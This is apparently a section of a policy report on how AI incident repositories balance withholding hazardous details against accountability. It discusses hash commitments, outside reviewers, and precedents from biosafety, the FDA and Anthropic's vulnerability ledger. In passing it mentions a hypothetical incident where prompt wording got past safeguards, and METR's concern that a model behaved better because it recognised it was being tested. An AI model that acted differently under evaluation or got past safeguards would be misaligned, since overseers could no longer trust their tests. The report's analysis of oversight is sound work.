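A defender of secrecy can argue that an agency can't take back a recipe once it is published. Under the invented figures given earlier for Case B, the expected harm from publishing the answers is ten times the benefit, so a few unjustified omissions may be acceptable if they prevent one such release.

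A full explanation of why a detail was withheld can also reveal the detail, so an honest agency may have to give reasons so vague that they sound like excuses.

Secrecy can also make people more willing to report. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which has received well over a million reports. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. If an AI repository exposed every careless developer, developers might report less.

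Citizens can hold a secret repository to account without all reading everything in it. They can elect or appoint people to read it for them, as they already do with military secrets. Few citizens could judge the transcript in Case B even if they had it.

These are good arguments, but they justify less than agencies tend to claim. The aviation system protects names and publishes many accounts, which is almost the reverse of what Case B needs. The last argument works only if the appointed readers can actually get the file and can say publicly that something is wrong.

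### What officials have found about excessive classification

People who have worked with government secrets often say that too much is classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. At a House hearing in August 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, guessed that the share across government could be about half, though neither she nor Kean had measured it.

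The Information Security Oversight Office came closer to a measurement in 2006. Intelligence agencies and other bodies had removed at least 25,315 records from the open shelves of the National Archives, saying they were still secret. The office's auditors checked a sample of 1,353 and judged that 64% met the standard for classification, 24% (about 325 records) clearly did not, and 12% were questionable.

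This audit is useful because the auditors could read the records, unlike the outsiders who argued over the Pentagon's removal of its test reports. It is a limited guide to AI incidents because it covered old papers that agencies had singled out for removal. The auditors also checked only whether each record met the classification rules, not whether the public would gain more from it than an enemy would. That stricter test might have found more errors.

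The audit couldn't establish motives either. Erwin Griswold, who as solicitor general had asked the Supreme Court in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassment to the government. That is one lawyer's opinion, and caution and habit could produce the same number of errors without any bad intent.

### The Select Agent Program

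The Federal Select Agent Program is the nearest American precedent for a restricted incident repository. It regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program, and laboratories must report any theft, loss or release to them.

A 2002 law bars the agencies from disclosing these notifications under FOIA. It also protects information that would show which laboratory holds which agent, but it doesn't let the agencies withhold anything from Congress. Keeping the locations secret is sensible, because a list of freezers containing anthrax would help a thief. But the law covers the whole notification, so it also protects details of little use to a thief, such as a report of a torn glove.

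Young and Penzenstadler (2015) investigated these laboratories for USA Today in *Inside America's secretive biolabs*. They used records requests to collect hundreds of accident reports, and found that regulators had cited more than 100 laboratories working with select agents for serious safety or security failings since 2003. Officials wouldn't name the laboratories. In 2016, after the newspaper won an appeal over its records request, the CDC admitted that its own laboratories had been referred for enforcement action six times. It had kept these violations secret while helping to run the programme.

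In an earlier case, in 2007, Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, used the Texas public records act to show that a worker at Texas A&M University had caught brucellosis in the laboratory the year before. The university hadn't told the CDC. The CDC suspended the university's select agent work, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. The CDC learned of the infection from the public because the state act gave access to records that the federal secrecy rule didn't cover.

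This history shows that enforcement can go on for years without the public being able to tell which institutions are careless. It doesn't prove that secrecy caused the accidents, and laboratories that publish everything have accidents too. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office also found that the programme wasn't structurally independent of the laboratories it inspected, because both agencies run laboratories of their own.

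The programme now publishes an annual summary, beginning with figures for 2015. The summaries count inspections, thefts, losses and releases, and usually list more than 100 releases a year. "Release" includes a worker's possible exposure inside the building, so the number sounds worse than it is. Readers can follow the trend and see which kinds of accident are common. But the summaries don't name the laboratories, so a town council still can't learn how many accidents a nearby laboratory had.

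### The testing centre that stopped publishing

Something similar has happened at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Some of its findings would count as AI incidents under the broad definition used here. In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources. Testing continued inside the government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports the same, citing two sources familiar with the centre.

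Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let publication resume "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's earlier work had warned businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask for the specific justification for blocking the reports. He also complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models.

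Some work was still published during the halt. Khanna's own letter cites a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which was made jointly with the UK AI Security Institute and posted on NIST's website in July. But in November the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as having stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

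At least three explanations could account for the withheld reports. Assessments of cyber capability can contain hazardous details, and officials may have wanted time to write rules for them. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a struggle over who controls model testing, and said some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that the White House might alter or mute findings that the technology industry disliked. The public can't tell which of these apply, because nobody has published a list of the withheld reports or the reason for withholding each one. The first explanation is weakest for the work on propaganda, since a finding that a chatbot repeats a government's slogans wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

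### An entry for every incident

The simplest safeguard is a rule that every incident gets a public entry, so that its existence is never secret. The entry for Case B would give at least a number, the quarter of the incident, the words "withheld as hazardous" and a review date. A repository could add the rest of the sample entry once an editor had finished it.

Agencies don't normally have to go this far. Since a 1976 court case about a secret CIA ship, the Glomar Explorer, they have sometimes answered FOIA requests by refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists. A repository that answered like this would hide the one fact that every other safeguard depends on, because a senator can't ask for a file without knowing that it exists.

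Even when the existence of an incident is sensitive, an entry with only a number and a calendar quarter reveals neither the kind of hazard nor the company. If publishing even that would be dangerous while the police are looking for a suspect, the repository could delay the entry for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and require an outside official to approve the delay.

A public entry proves that the agency knew about an incident by a certain date. This makes inaction harder to hide, because people can ask why an incident still has no remedy after a year. The entry doesn't prove that its description is fair, and the repository can't cover incidents that nobody reported, like the infection at Texas A&M.

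### How a hash commitment works

An agency that keeps a file for ten years could alter it before anyone else reads it. A hash commitment makes such a change detectable. The agency runs the file through a hash function, a published procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. It publishes the code immediately and the file later. Anyone can then run the same procedure on the file and check that the codes match.

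The commitment has to be binding, meaning that the agency can't later produce a different document with the same code. SHA-3-512, a standard function, produces a 512-bit code, normally written as 128 letters and digits. Changing one comma in the document changes the whole code unpredictably. No computer could come close to making the about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts needed to find a second document that matches an existing code, or the about 10⁷⁷ an agency would need to prepare two documents with the same code before publishing either.

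The code also has to be hiding, which means that it reveals nothing about the document. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, but anyone can guess a text, compute its code and check whether the two codes match. A long transcript is safe from this because nobody could guess every word, but a short record is not. For example, if a record consists only of a developer, a type of hazard and a date, then ten developers, five hazards and 365 dates give 18,250 possible records, and a laptop can try them all in less than a second.

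The remedy is to add a long random number before computing the code:

c = H(r, m)

Here m is the document, r is the random number, H is the hash function and c is the published code. The agency reveals r together with m. If r has 256 bits, an attacker who guesses the document correctly still has to guess r, which would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. The agency must keep r as carefully as the document, because nobody can check the commitment without it.

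The random number r also prevents a thief from using the public code to prove to buyers that a stolen file is genuine, as long as the agency stores r separately from the file.

An incident repository should also commit to each withheld passage separately. In Case B, the wording that got past the safeguards comes up for review in June 2027 and the biological answers in January 2032. With a single code for the whole record, the repository could publish the wording in 2027 but couldn't prove that it was the original without publishing the answers too. Separate codes solve this, but each covers a shorter text that is easier to guess, so the random number matters more. In Case A, the name of the affected software is only a word or two, and without the random number an attacker with a list of 300 server products could test each one against the code.

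### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic uses this method for software flaws that its models find in open-source programs. Its ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, each a SHA-3-512 code computed from the details of one finding. Anthropic reveals the details in stages (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the people who maintain the software | The code and the date of the commitment |
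| After it has told them | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the name of the software, the type of flaw and normally the full document, so that anyone can check the code |

The accompanying counts show progress in finding and fixing flaws without revealing any that are unpatched. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers across 680 projects, most of them without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12% of those reported. A legislator could see from these figures that finding flaws is no longer the slow part, and could ask who will pay for the repairs.

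Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each code, including the title, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it. The list doesn't include a random number. For most entries this probably does no harm, because nobody is likely to guess pages of technical prose word for word. But Anthropic records any field it doesn't know as empty, and an entry with many empty fields would be easier to guess. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to copy the design for short incident records.

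The ledger's commitments also leave much unproved. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code. Outsiders can rely only on the date of the first public copy. Anthropic promises never to remove a code and publishes another code for each dated version of the data, but only someone who saved the earlier versions can check that nothing has disappeared. A government repository could avoid relying on volunteers to save copies by sending its list to several independent libraries. The company Surety has printed hash codes in the New York Times since the 1990s for the same reason.

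Withdrawn entries are a weak point. Anthropic withdraws a commitment if, for example, the finding duplicates a known problem, or if someone edits its details, which creates a new code. If the details are not yet public, the old entry shows only its code and date, marked as withdrawn. The reason for a withdrawal may well be innocent. On 2 November, three of the totals were lower than a month before, and Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. But a repository could use the same procedure to replace an embarrassing record with a milder one, so it should keep both versions and let an outside reader compare them.

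No commitment can show that the ledger is complete. Anthropic's ledger covers findings that it has reported or plans to report, so a flaw that it decided never to report would have no entry. A repository can do somewhat better by giving everyone who submits a report a numbered receipt with the code on it. If the entry never appears, the developer in Case A or the company whose network the agent entered could show the receipt to a newspaper. This fails if everyone who knows about the incident prefers to keep quiet.

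A matching code doesn't prove that the original document was true or complete. Developer B could delete half the transcript in Case B before handing it over, and the code would still match the half that was left. A match also doesn't show that withholding was justified, since an agency could honestly commit to a file that it had no good reason to keep secret.

### Outside reviewers

Someone has to read the omitted material to judge whether the omission is justified. METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic, and its *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

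The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), set out a method that a repository could adopt. METR compared the full and redacted texts to assess what kind of material Anthropic had cut and how much, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts relatively small, accurately marked and justified on balance. The marking matters because if a reviewer confirms that every cut is visible where it occurs, readers can trust that the rest of the text is complete.

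METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable its newer models were. In response, the final version described the kind of evidence METR had seen. Reviewing drafts lets a reviewer improve a public entry before anyone relies on it.

A reviewer who reads the full text can still disagree with it. When METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, it accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but objected to several of the arguments. Its main worry was that the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. Readers without access to the full report learned about its weaknesses from METR's review.

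A reviewer who checks only a document's redactions will miss evidence that was never in the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) found no specific redactions to comment on, but the report it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests. A repository's reviewer therefore needs access to the evidence behind a record as well as the record itself.

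The hardest test came in November 2026, after METR had spent about 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it could share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without the right to disclose the redactions, METR could have published only its conclusions, and readers wouldn't have known how little of the supporting evidence they were seeing.

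METR had also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration of the company's AI research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was consistent with the company's best guess but omitted its doubt. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it covered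 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces at length. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. Both reasons may be true, but on his argument the same detail would help competitors and endanger the public, so outsiders can't tell which reason decided the matter. With the separate labels for hazard and commercial secrecy in a public entry, the editor would at least have to say which reason was enough by itself.

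Reviewers also create risks. METR takes no payment for this work, but the companies give it access to their models and can end the arrangement. The companies also have to trust METR's security. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for using public AI models. METR believed that the attackers had reached no sensitive information. For an incident repository, Congress or a court should choose the reviewers so that an agency can't drop one it dislikes. The reviewers should read the most hazardous files only on the repository's computers.

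Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how informative a good reviewer's judgment is. Suppose 24% of omissions are unjustified, as in the National Archives audit, and that a reviewer objects to 80% of those and mistakenly to 5% of the justified ones (invented but plausible rates). The probability that an omission is unjustified then rises to about 83% if the reviewer objects and falls to about 6% if the reviewer is satisfied. It would stay at 24% with a reviewer who never objected to anything.

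A reviewer with little time could read a random sample. Suppose 20 of a repository's 200 restricted files were withheld without good reason. A reviewer who draws 30 files at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only two files are bad, the chance falls to 28%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal a habit of secrecy but may well miss a single cover-up. The reviewer should always read the files in which the agency's own conduct is at issue, and should draw the sample personally. Hash commitments also keep the agency from secretly rewriting a file after learning that the reviewer has picked it.

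### Congress, inspectors general and courts

Private reviewers can publish criticism, but they can't compel anyone to hand over a file. Three kinds of official body sometimes can.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and hold closed hearings. The Senate Intelligence Committee spent about five years studying the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects, and in December 2014 it published a redacted summary of roughly 500 pages. The full study, about 6,700 pages long, stayed classified. The summary gave the public a detailed account of misconduct, based on files that no journalist could have obtained.

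This kind of oversight depends on who holds power. Khanna, a member of the minority party, could ask the Commerce Department to answer by 1 September but couldn't issue a subpoena. Budd's letter didn't succeed either, although he belonged to the president's party. The centre still wasn't publishing in November, more than four months after he wrote. A statute could make oversight less dependent on elections by giving both the majority and minority leaders of a committee the right to read restricted files on request.

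Inspectors general are auditors inside federal agencies who report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. They can read nearly all of the agency's records and know how it works. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency staff had improperly accessed computers that the Senate committee was using for its study. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 also required inspectors general to check how their agencies applied the classification rules. Their weakness is that the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

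Courts can order an agency to release a record, which neither METR nor an inspector general can do. In a FOIA case, a judge may read the disputed text in private. Congress confirmed in 1974 that this power covers classified records, after the Supreme Court had held that judges couldn't question a record's classification. Since Vaughn v. Rosen (1973), courts have also usually required an agency to list the records or passages it is withholding, with a reason for each. A repository that labels every omission in its public entries would already have most of this list.

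Judges seldom overrule officials on national security, which can leave an agency's mistakes hidden. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused on security grounds, and in United States v. Reynolds (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal, although no judge had read the report. The families obtained it decades later and found that it described missing heat shields and other maintenance failings but gave no details of the secret equipment.

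A federal appeals court refused to reopen Reynolds in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have meant that facts about the bomber itself were sensitive. The accident report therefore doesn't prove bad faith. But the evidence of negligence was in the same document as the supposed secret, which is why a judge should read the withheld part of an incident record before ruling on it.

Lawsuits are also slow and don't always get the documents released. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records of the unpublished White House framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

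### Counting what is withheld

Federal agencies must report each year how often they used each FOIA exemption. A repository could regularly publish similar figures for its restricted files, which could help a committee or a journalist decide where to look. The figures below are invented examples.

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents received | 240 | 260 |
| Incidents with a detail withheld as hazardous | 30 | 75 |
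| Restrictions reviewed | 40 | 60 |
| Restrictions lifted after review | 22 | 3 |
| Reviews overdue | 1 | 19 |

The share of incidents with a hazardous omission rises from about 13% to 29%, while the share of reviews that lift a restriction falls from 55% to 5%. The incidents may have become more dangerous, a new director may have told staff to take no chances, or the staff may have become too busy to review anything properly. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but they give an inspector general grounds to pull some of the 57 files in which a reviewer extended the restriction in 2028 and check the reviewer's written reasons.

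Counts are easy to falsify if nobody can check them. The rule that every incident gets a public entry lets anyone add up the entries and their labels and compare the result with the agency's total.

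## What withholding costs outside researchers and defenders

Even an omission that a reviewer confirms is justified has drawbacks, mostly for scientists and engineers outside the agency who could have put the missing detail to good use.

Outside researchers and defenders can't check a result without the evidence behind it, or see a pattern across many incidents if editors leave out the field the incidents have in common. They may also be exposed to a danger that nobody has told them about. Knowledge becomes concentrated in the few firms and agencies that can read everything, so outsiders gradually become less able to help or to object.

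In Case A, an outside researcher can't tell whether the agent discovered the server flaw or found it described in its test files. A small clinic that is on no contact list keeps running the flawed software. In Case B, no outside biologist can test the government's judgement that the answers would help a trained person. If that judgement is wrong, it may go uncorrected until the 2032 review.

### Botulinum "type H"

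Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin against it. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of the toxin, the first in more than 40 years, from bacteria that had made a baby ill. The team called the toxin type H and reported that the available antitoxins didn't neutralise it. The Journal of Infectious Diseases normally requires authors to publish the genetic sequence of a new toxin, but it let the team withhold type H's sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin.

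NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that CDC scientists had found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile protected mice. They also concluded that type H was a natural hybrid of two known types. The full results followed in June 2015.

Restricted sharing delayed this finding by roughly two to three years. NPR (2014) found that the CDC first asked for the bacteria in 2011 and received them in January 2014. Officials from several agencies made the same request when they met Arnon in May 2012. That September, an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon, saying he was close to giving up. The CDC got its answer within 11 months of receiving the bacteria.

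The missing sequence caused little of that delay, because the CDC needed the bacteria for its tests and had been asking for them long before the papers came out. But the missing sequence did hold up other laboratories. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, repeatedly asked for it and said that even part of it would have helped laboratories recognise patients poisoned by the new toxin. He and others waited 14 months, until scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the sequence in December 2014.

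A specialist could already find reasons for doubt in the redacted papers. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) pointed out that the bacteria produced two toxins at once, which made the tests hard to interpret, and that the published results suggested a hybrid toxin. But he couldn't settle the matter without the withheld material.

In CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, Arnon explained that the California department had recognised the toxin's potential as a weapon and had discussed with federal agencies how to publish. When the antitoxin proved effective, the department told critics that it didn't normally deal with possible national security threats, and had proceeded carefully because it saw no immediate danger. Arnon's emails show that he also worried about hackers, and that anyone could request the sequence under the state's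 public records act. These fears were reasonable, but they don't explain why he kept the bacteria from the CDC.

Experts disagreed about the redaction at the time. In Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery*, David Relman, a member of the federal biosecurity advisory board, said the team had done the right thing in an unusual case. Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu paper the same board had wanted to redact, thought the team should have waited for an antitoxin and then published everything. One of the journal's reviewers gave similar advice. A department official argued that even partial information would help doctors, but Fouchier replied that laboratories couldn't use it to recognise the new strain.

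It was also unclear who had decided that the sequence was too dangerous to publish. The journal's editorial told readers that a government committee had reviewed and approved the papers, and one of its editors said the journal would have been uncomfortable without the agencies' views. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the US health department that officials had never seen the manuscripts and hadn't recommended withholding the sequence. The journal had therefore relied partly on a judgement that no agency had made. A repository can avoid this confusion by recording who decided on each omission and what evidence they had read.

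CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reported that Paul Keim, a former chair of the advisory board, approved of publishing a warning without the sequence and of sending the bacteria to vetted laboratories. But he thought the laboratories should have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps before the papers appeared. He also thought the team could have shared the sequence under confidentiality agreements, or through a third party with no stake in the research. The Paraphrase Project later used an outside body in a similar way.

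The original alarm had some basis. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019), which Arnon co-authored, noted that the existing antitoxin neutralises the new toxin far less potently than it does the ordinary one. Scientists could learn this only by comparing results from several laboratories, which is a reason to share such material early with a few laboratories that can test it.

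### Hidden device reports and crash narratives

In the type H case, other scientists at least knew what they were missing, but if an agency hides whole records, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask for.

For about 20 years, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 medical devices report many injuries and malfunctions to an internal database instead of the public one that doctors and researchers use. Deaths still had to go into the public database. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the internal database had received at least 1.1 million incident reports since 2016. Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, said he had never heard of the programme, according to MassDevice.

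The FDA's public database badly understated the problems with surgical staplers. In 2016 it received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. The FDA had created the hidden reporting programme for problems it considered well known and well documented, but surgeons couldn't see the reports. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler malfunction, had to survey his colleagues to learn how common the problem was. More than two thirds of them had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

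In Kaiser Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*, researchers called for the agency to release the reports. The FDA then closed the programme and promised to open the old records (Kaiser Health News, *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*). *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database* (Lupkin, 2019) reports that the agency went on to publish records of 5.7 million incidents. But Jewett (2019), in *Reports Of Patients' Deaths Linked To Heart Devices Lurk Below Radar*, found that a second exemption was still keeping reports of deaths out of public view that December, and that people who requested them could wait up to two years.

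US records of crashes involving driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, are more open. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which such a system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, and it publishes the reports. But it has let companies claim confidentiality for the system's version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Tesla claimed it for nearly all of its early narratives.

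The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes, 273 of them involving Teslas. Without the narratives, readers often couldn't tell what the car had done or how the driver had reacted. NHTSA's staff could find out, and in April 2024 they published an analysis that began with 956 reported Tesla crashes and described many collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. When The Washington Post sued for the withheld details, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to judge its software.

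The FDA withheld stapler reports to simplify paperwork, and Tesla wanted crash details withheld to protect its business. Neither was guarding dangerous information, so the two cases can't show whether withholding hazardous details does more harm than it prevents. They do show that how much outsiders can learn depends heavily on what an agency withholds. Outsiders could still use the crash data to count incidents and ask questions, while the FDA's exemption made a common problem look rare.

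Withholding hazardous details can also distort statistics, because the records that contain them differ from the rest. The imaginary repository described earlier receives 240 incidents in a year, 30 of them with hazardous details. If a gap in the test environment caused 42 of the 210 ordinary incidents (20%) and 18 of the 30 hazardous ones (60%), the true share is 60 out of 240, or 25%. But if the repository withholds the cause of all 30 hazardous incidents, outsiders will calculate 20%, and they won't learn that the same gap caused most of the hazardous ones. The sample entry for Case A avoids this by giving the cause in general terms.

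### Checking the claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues found thousands of software flaws using Claude Mythos Preview, but in April 2026 more than 99% were still unpatched and had not been publicly described. The team acknowledged that this made some of its claims difficult to verify. It published hash commitments to documents about some of the flaws and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. It also had security contractors check 198 reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But Anthropic had hired the contractors and outsiders couldn't read the reports, so the public still had to rely on the company's account.

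Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) describes the first weeks of the programme that gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work. By the time it was published, security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real and 1,094 (62%) to be high or critical.

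Some organisations outside Anthropic could test the model directly. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to complete both of its simulated network attacks, and the model also did best in the ExploitGym tests. These results make the April claims more believable because they show that the model has the necessary skill, but they can't show how many of the undisclosed flaws were real.

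In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models, thought it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws it found, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic attributed the low number of patches to most reports being recent and to some maintainers being so overloaded that they had asked it to slow down. But maintainers would also leave reports unpatched if the reports were worthless, and someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell which explanation was right.

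Outsiders then tried to check the claims against Anthropic's ledger of hash commitments. In June, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found only 27 fixed flaws there, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published security advisories. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 421 on the accompanying dashboard. The two totals may have covered different things, but readers had no way to reconcile them. Anthropic had also updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its stated dates for revealing each flaw were unreliable.

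Garrity's most useful result was that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the software's maintainers did. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, and these flaws may not be typical of the rest. But the gap is large, and the security firms' figure of 62% in May is consistent with it.

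The maintainers were in the best position to reproduce a finding, but each could normally see only the reports about their own software. Their experiences varied. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that it found while testing the model. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports of vulnerabilities. Garrity relays the maintainer's account that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Neither project's results can be generalized to the hundreds of others.

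Anthropic reported that 230 of the flaws had numbers in the public catalogue by 2 November. The security firms' confirmation rate had reached 94%, but that includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer was unlikely to fix. Outsiders now have good evidence that Claude models can find many real flaws, but they had to wait months for it, and the claimed severity looks too high.

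### Who could share the findings

The organisations in Project Glasswing knew more than the public, but at first it wasn't clear whether they could share it. Anthropic had said that it would share what partners learned, which ITPro, in *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, took to mean that the partners couldn't publish findings themselves. In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws.

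Anthropic denied that it had imposed silence. A spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). Anthropic said that partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared attackers would target them, and that it had written this into their contracts. This is plausible, since a company has good reason to hide its own unpatched flaws. But the contracts don't seem to be public, and no partner seems to have given its own account, so outsiders can't tell how restrictive the terms were.

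The terms matter because companies share software. If one partner found a flaw in a library that a hundred other companies used, those companies needed the warning as much as the partner did. For about five weeks after the launch, a partner may have been unsure whether it could give that warning. In Case A, the repository and the software maker should agree in writing on whom the maker may tell and when, so that nobody has to negotiate this during an emergency.

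Knowledge also became concentrated in a small group. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was reportedly still negotiating its terms, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Adding partners spreads the knowledge but makes leaks more likely. The article also notes that Anthropic sells a product that scans for flaws, so it earns money from protecting customers against the kind of attack it warns about. That is another reason to want independent checks of the warnings, though it doesn't make them false.

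### When secrecy bought time

A period of secrecy can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers learn about them. Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had in Firefox 148, when it used an earlier Claude model. If it had published each flaw as it was found, attackers could have used the descriptions while its engineers were still working through the rest. DNA companies likewise updated their screening software before the Paraphrase Project's paper appeared. In both cases, the people who could make the repairs had the details from the start.

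Volunteers who maintain open-source software have been less able to use the time. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to them by 22 May, according to a copy of Anthropic's dashboard text, and 5,087 by 2 November, or about 7.5 for each of the 680 projects. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A volunteer who fixed 7.5 such flaws one after another would need 15 weeks, longer than the usual 90-day embargo. This estimate is rough, because many of the flaws are less serious and some projects have several maintainers. But it suggests that longer secrecy would help less than paying more people to write patches.

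Withholding a flaw from its maintainer as well as from the public has no such benefit. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In September, fewer than one in ten candidate flaws had reached a maintainer. Anthropic has good reason to check reports first, because false alarms waste volunteers' time, but real flaws stay open while they wait to be checked.

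The type H case went wrong in a similar way. Arnon's caution might have allowed time to prepare an antitoxin, but for two years the CDC couldn't test the one it already had. Nobody knows whether withholding the sequence prevented an attack. The fact that none occurred is weak evidence, since very few people could have attempted one. For Case B, the repository should therefore identify which laboratories could test existing treatments and give them what they need before it begins years of routine reviews.

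### Which questions need the restricted file

Garrity worked out the gap in severity ratings using only two ratings for each finding, without seeing any unpatched flaws. He couldn't explain the gap because the ledger doesn't publish the separate scores behind each rating, such as how difficult an attack would be. Anthropic could add those scores for patched flaws at little risk.

Many other questions about incidents need no hazardous detail either.

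| Research question | Detail that would answer it | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Are such incidents becoming more common? | The quarter and the kind of harm, for every incident | Public entry |
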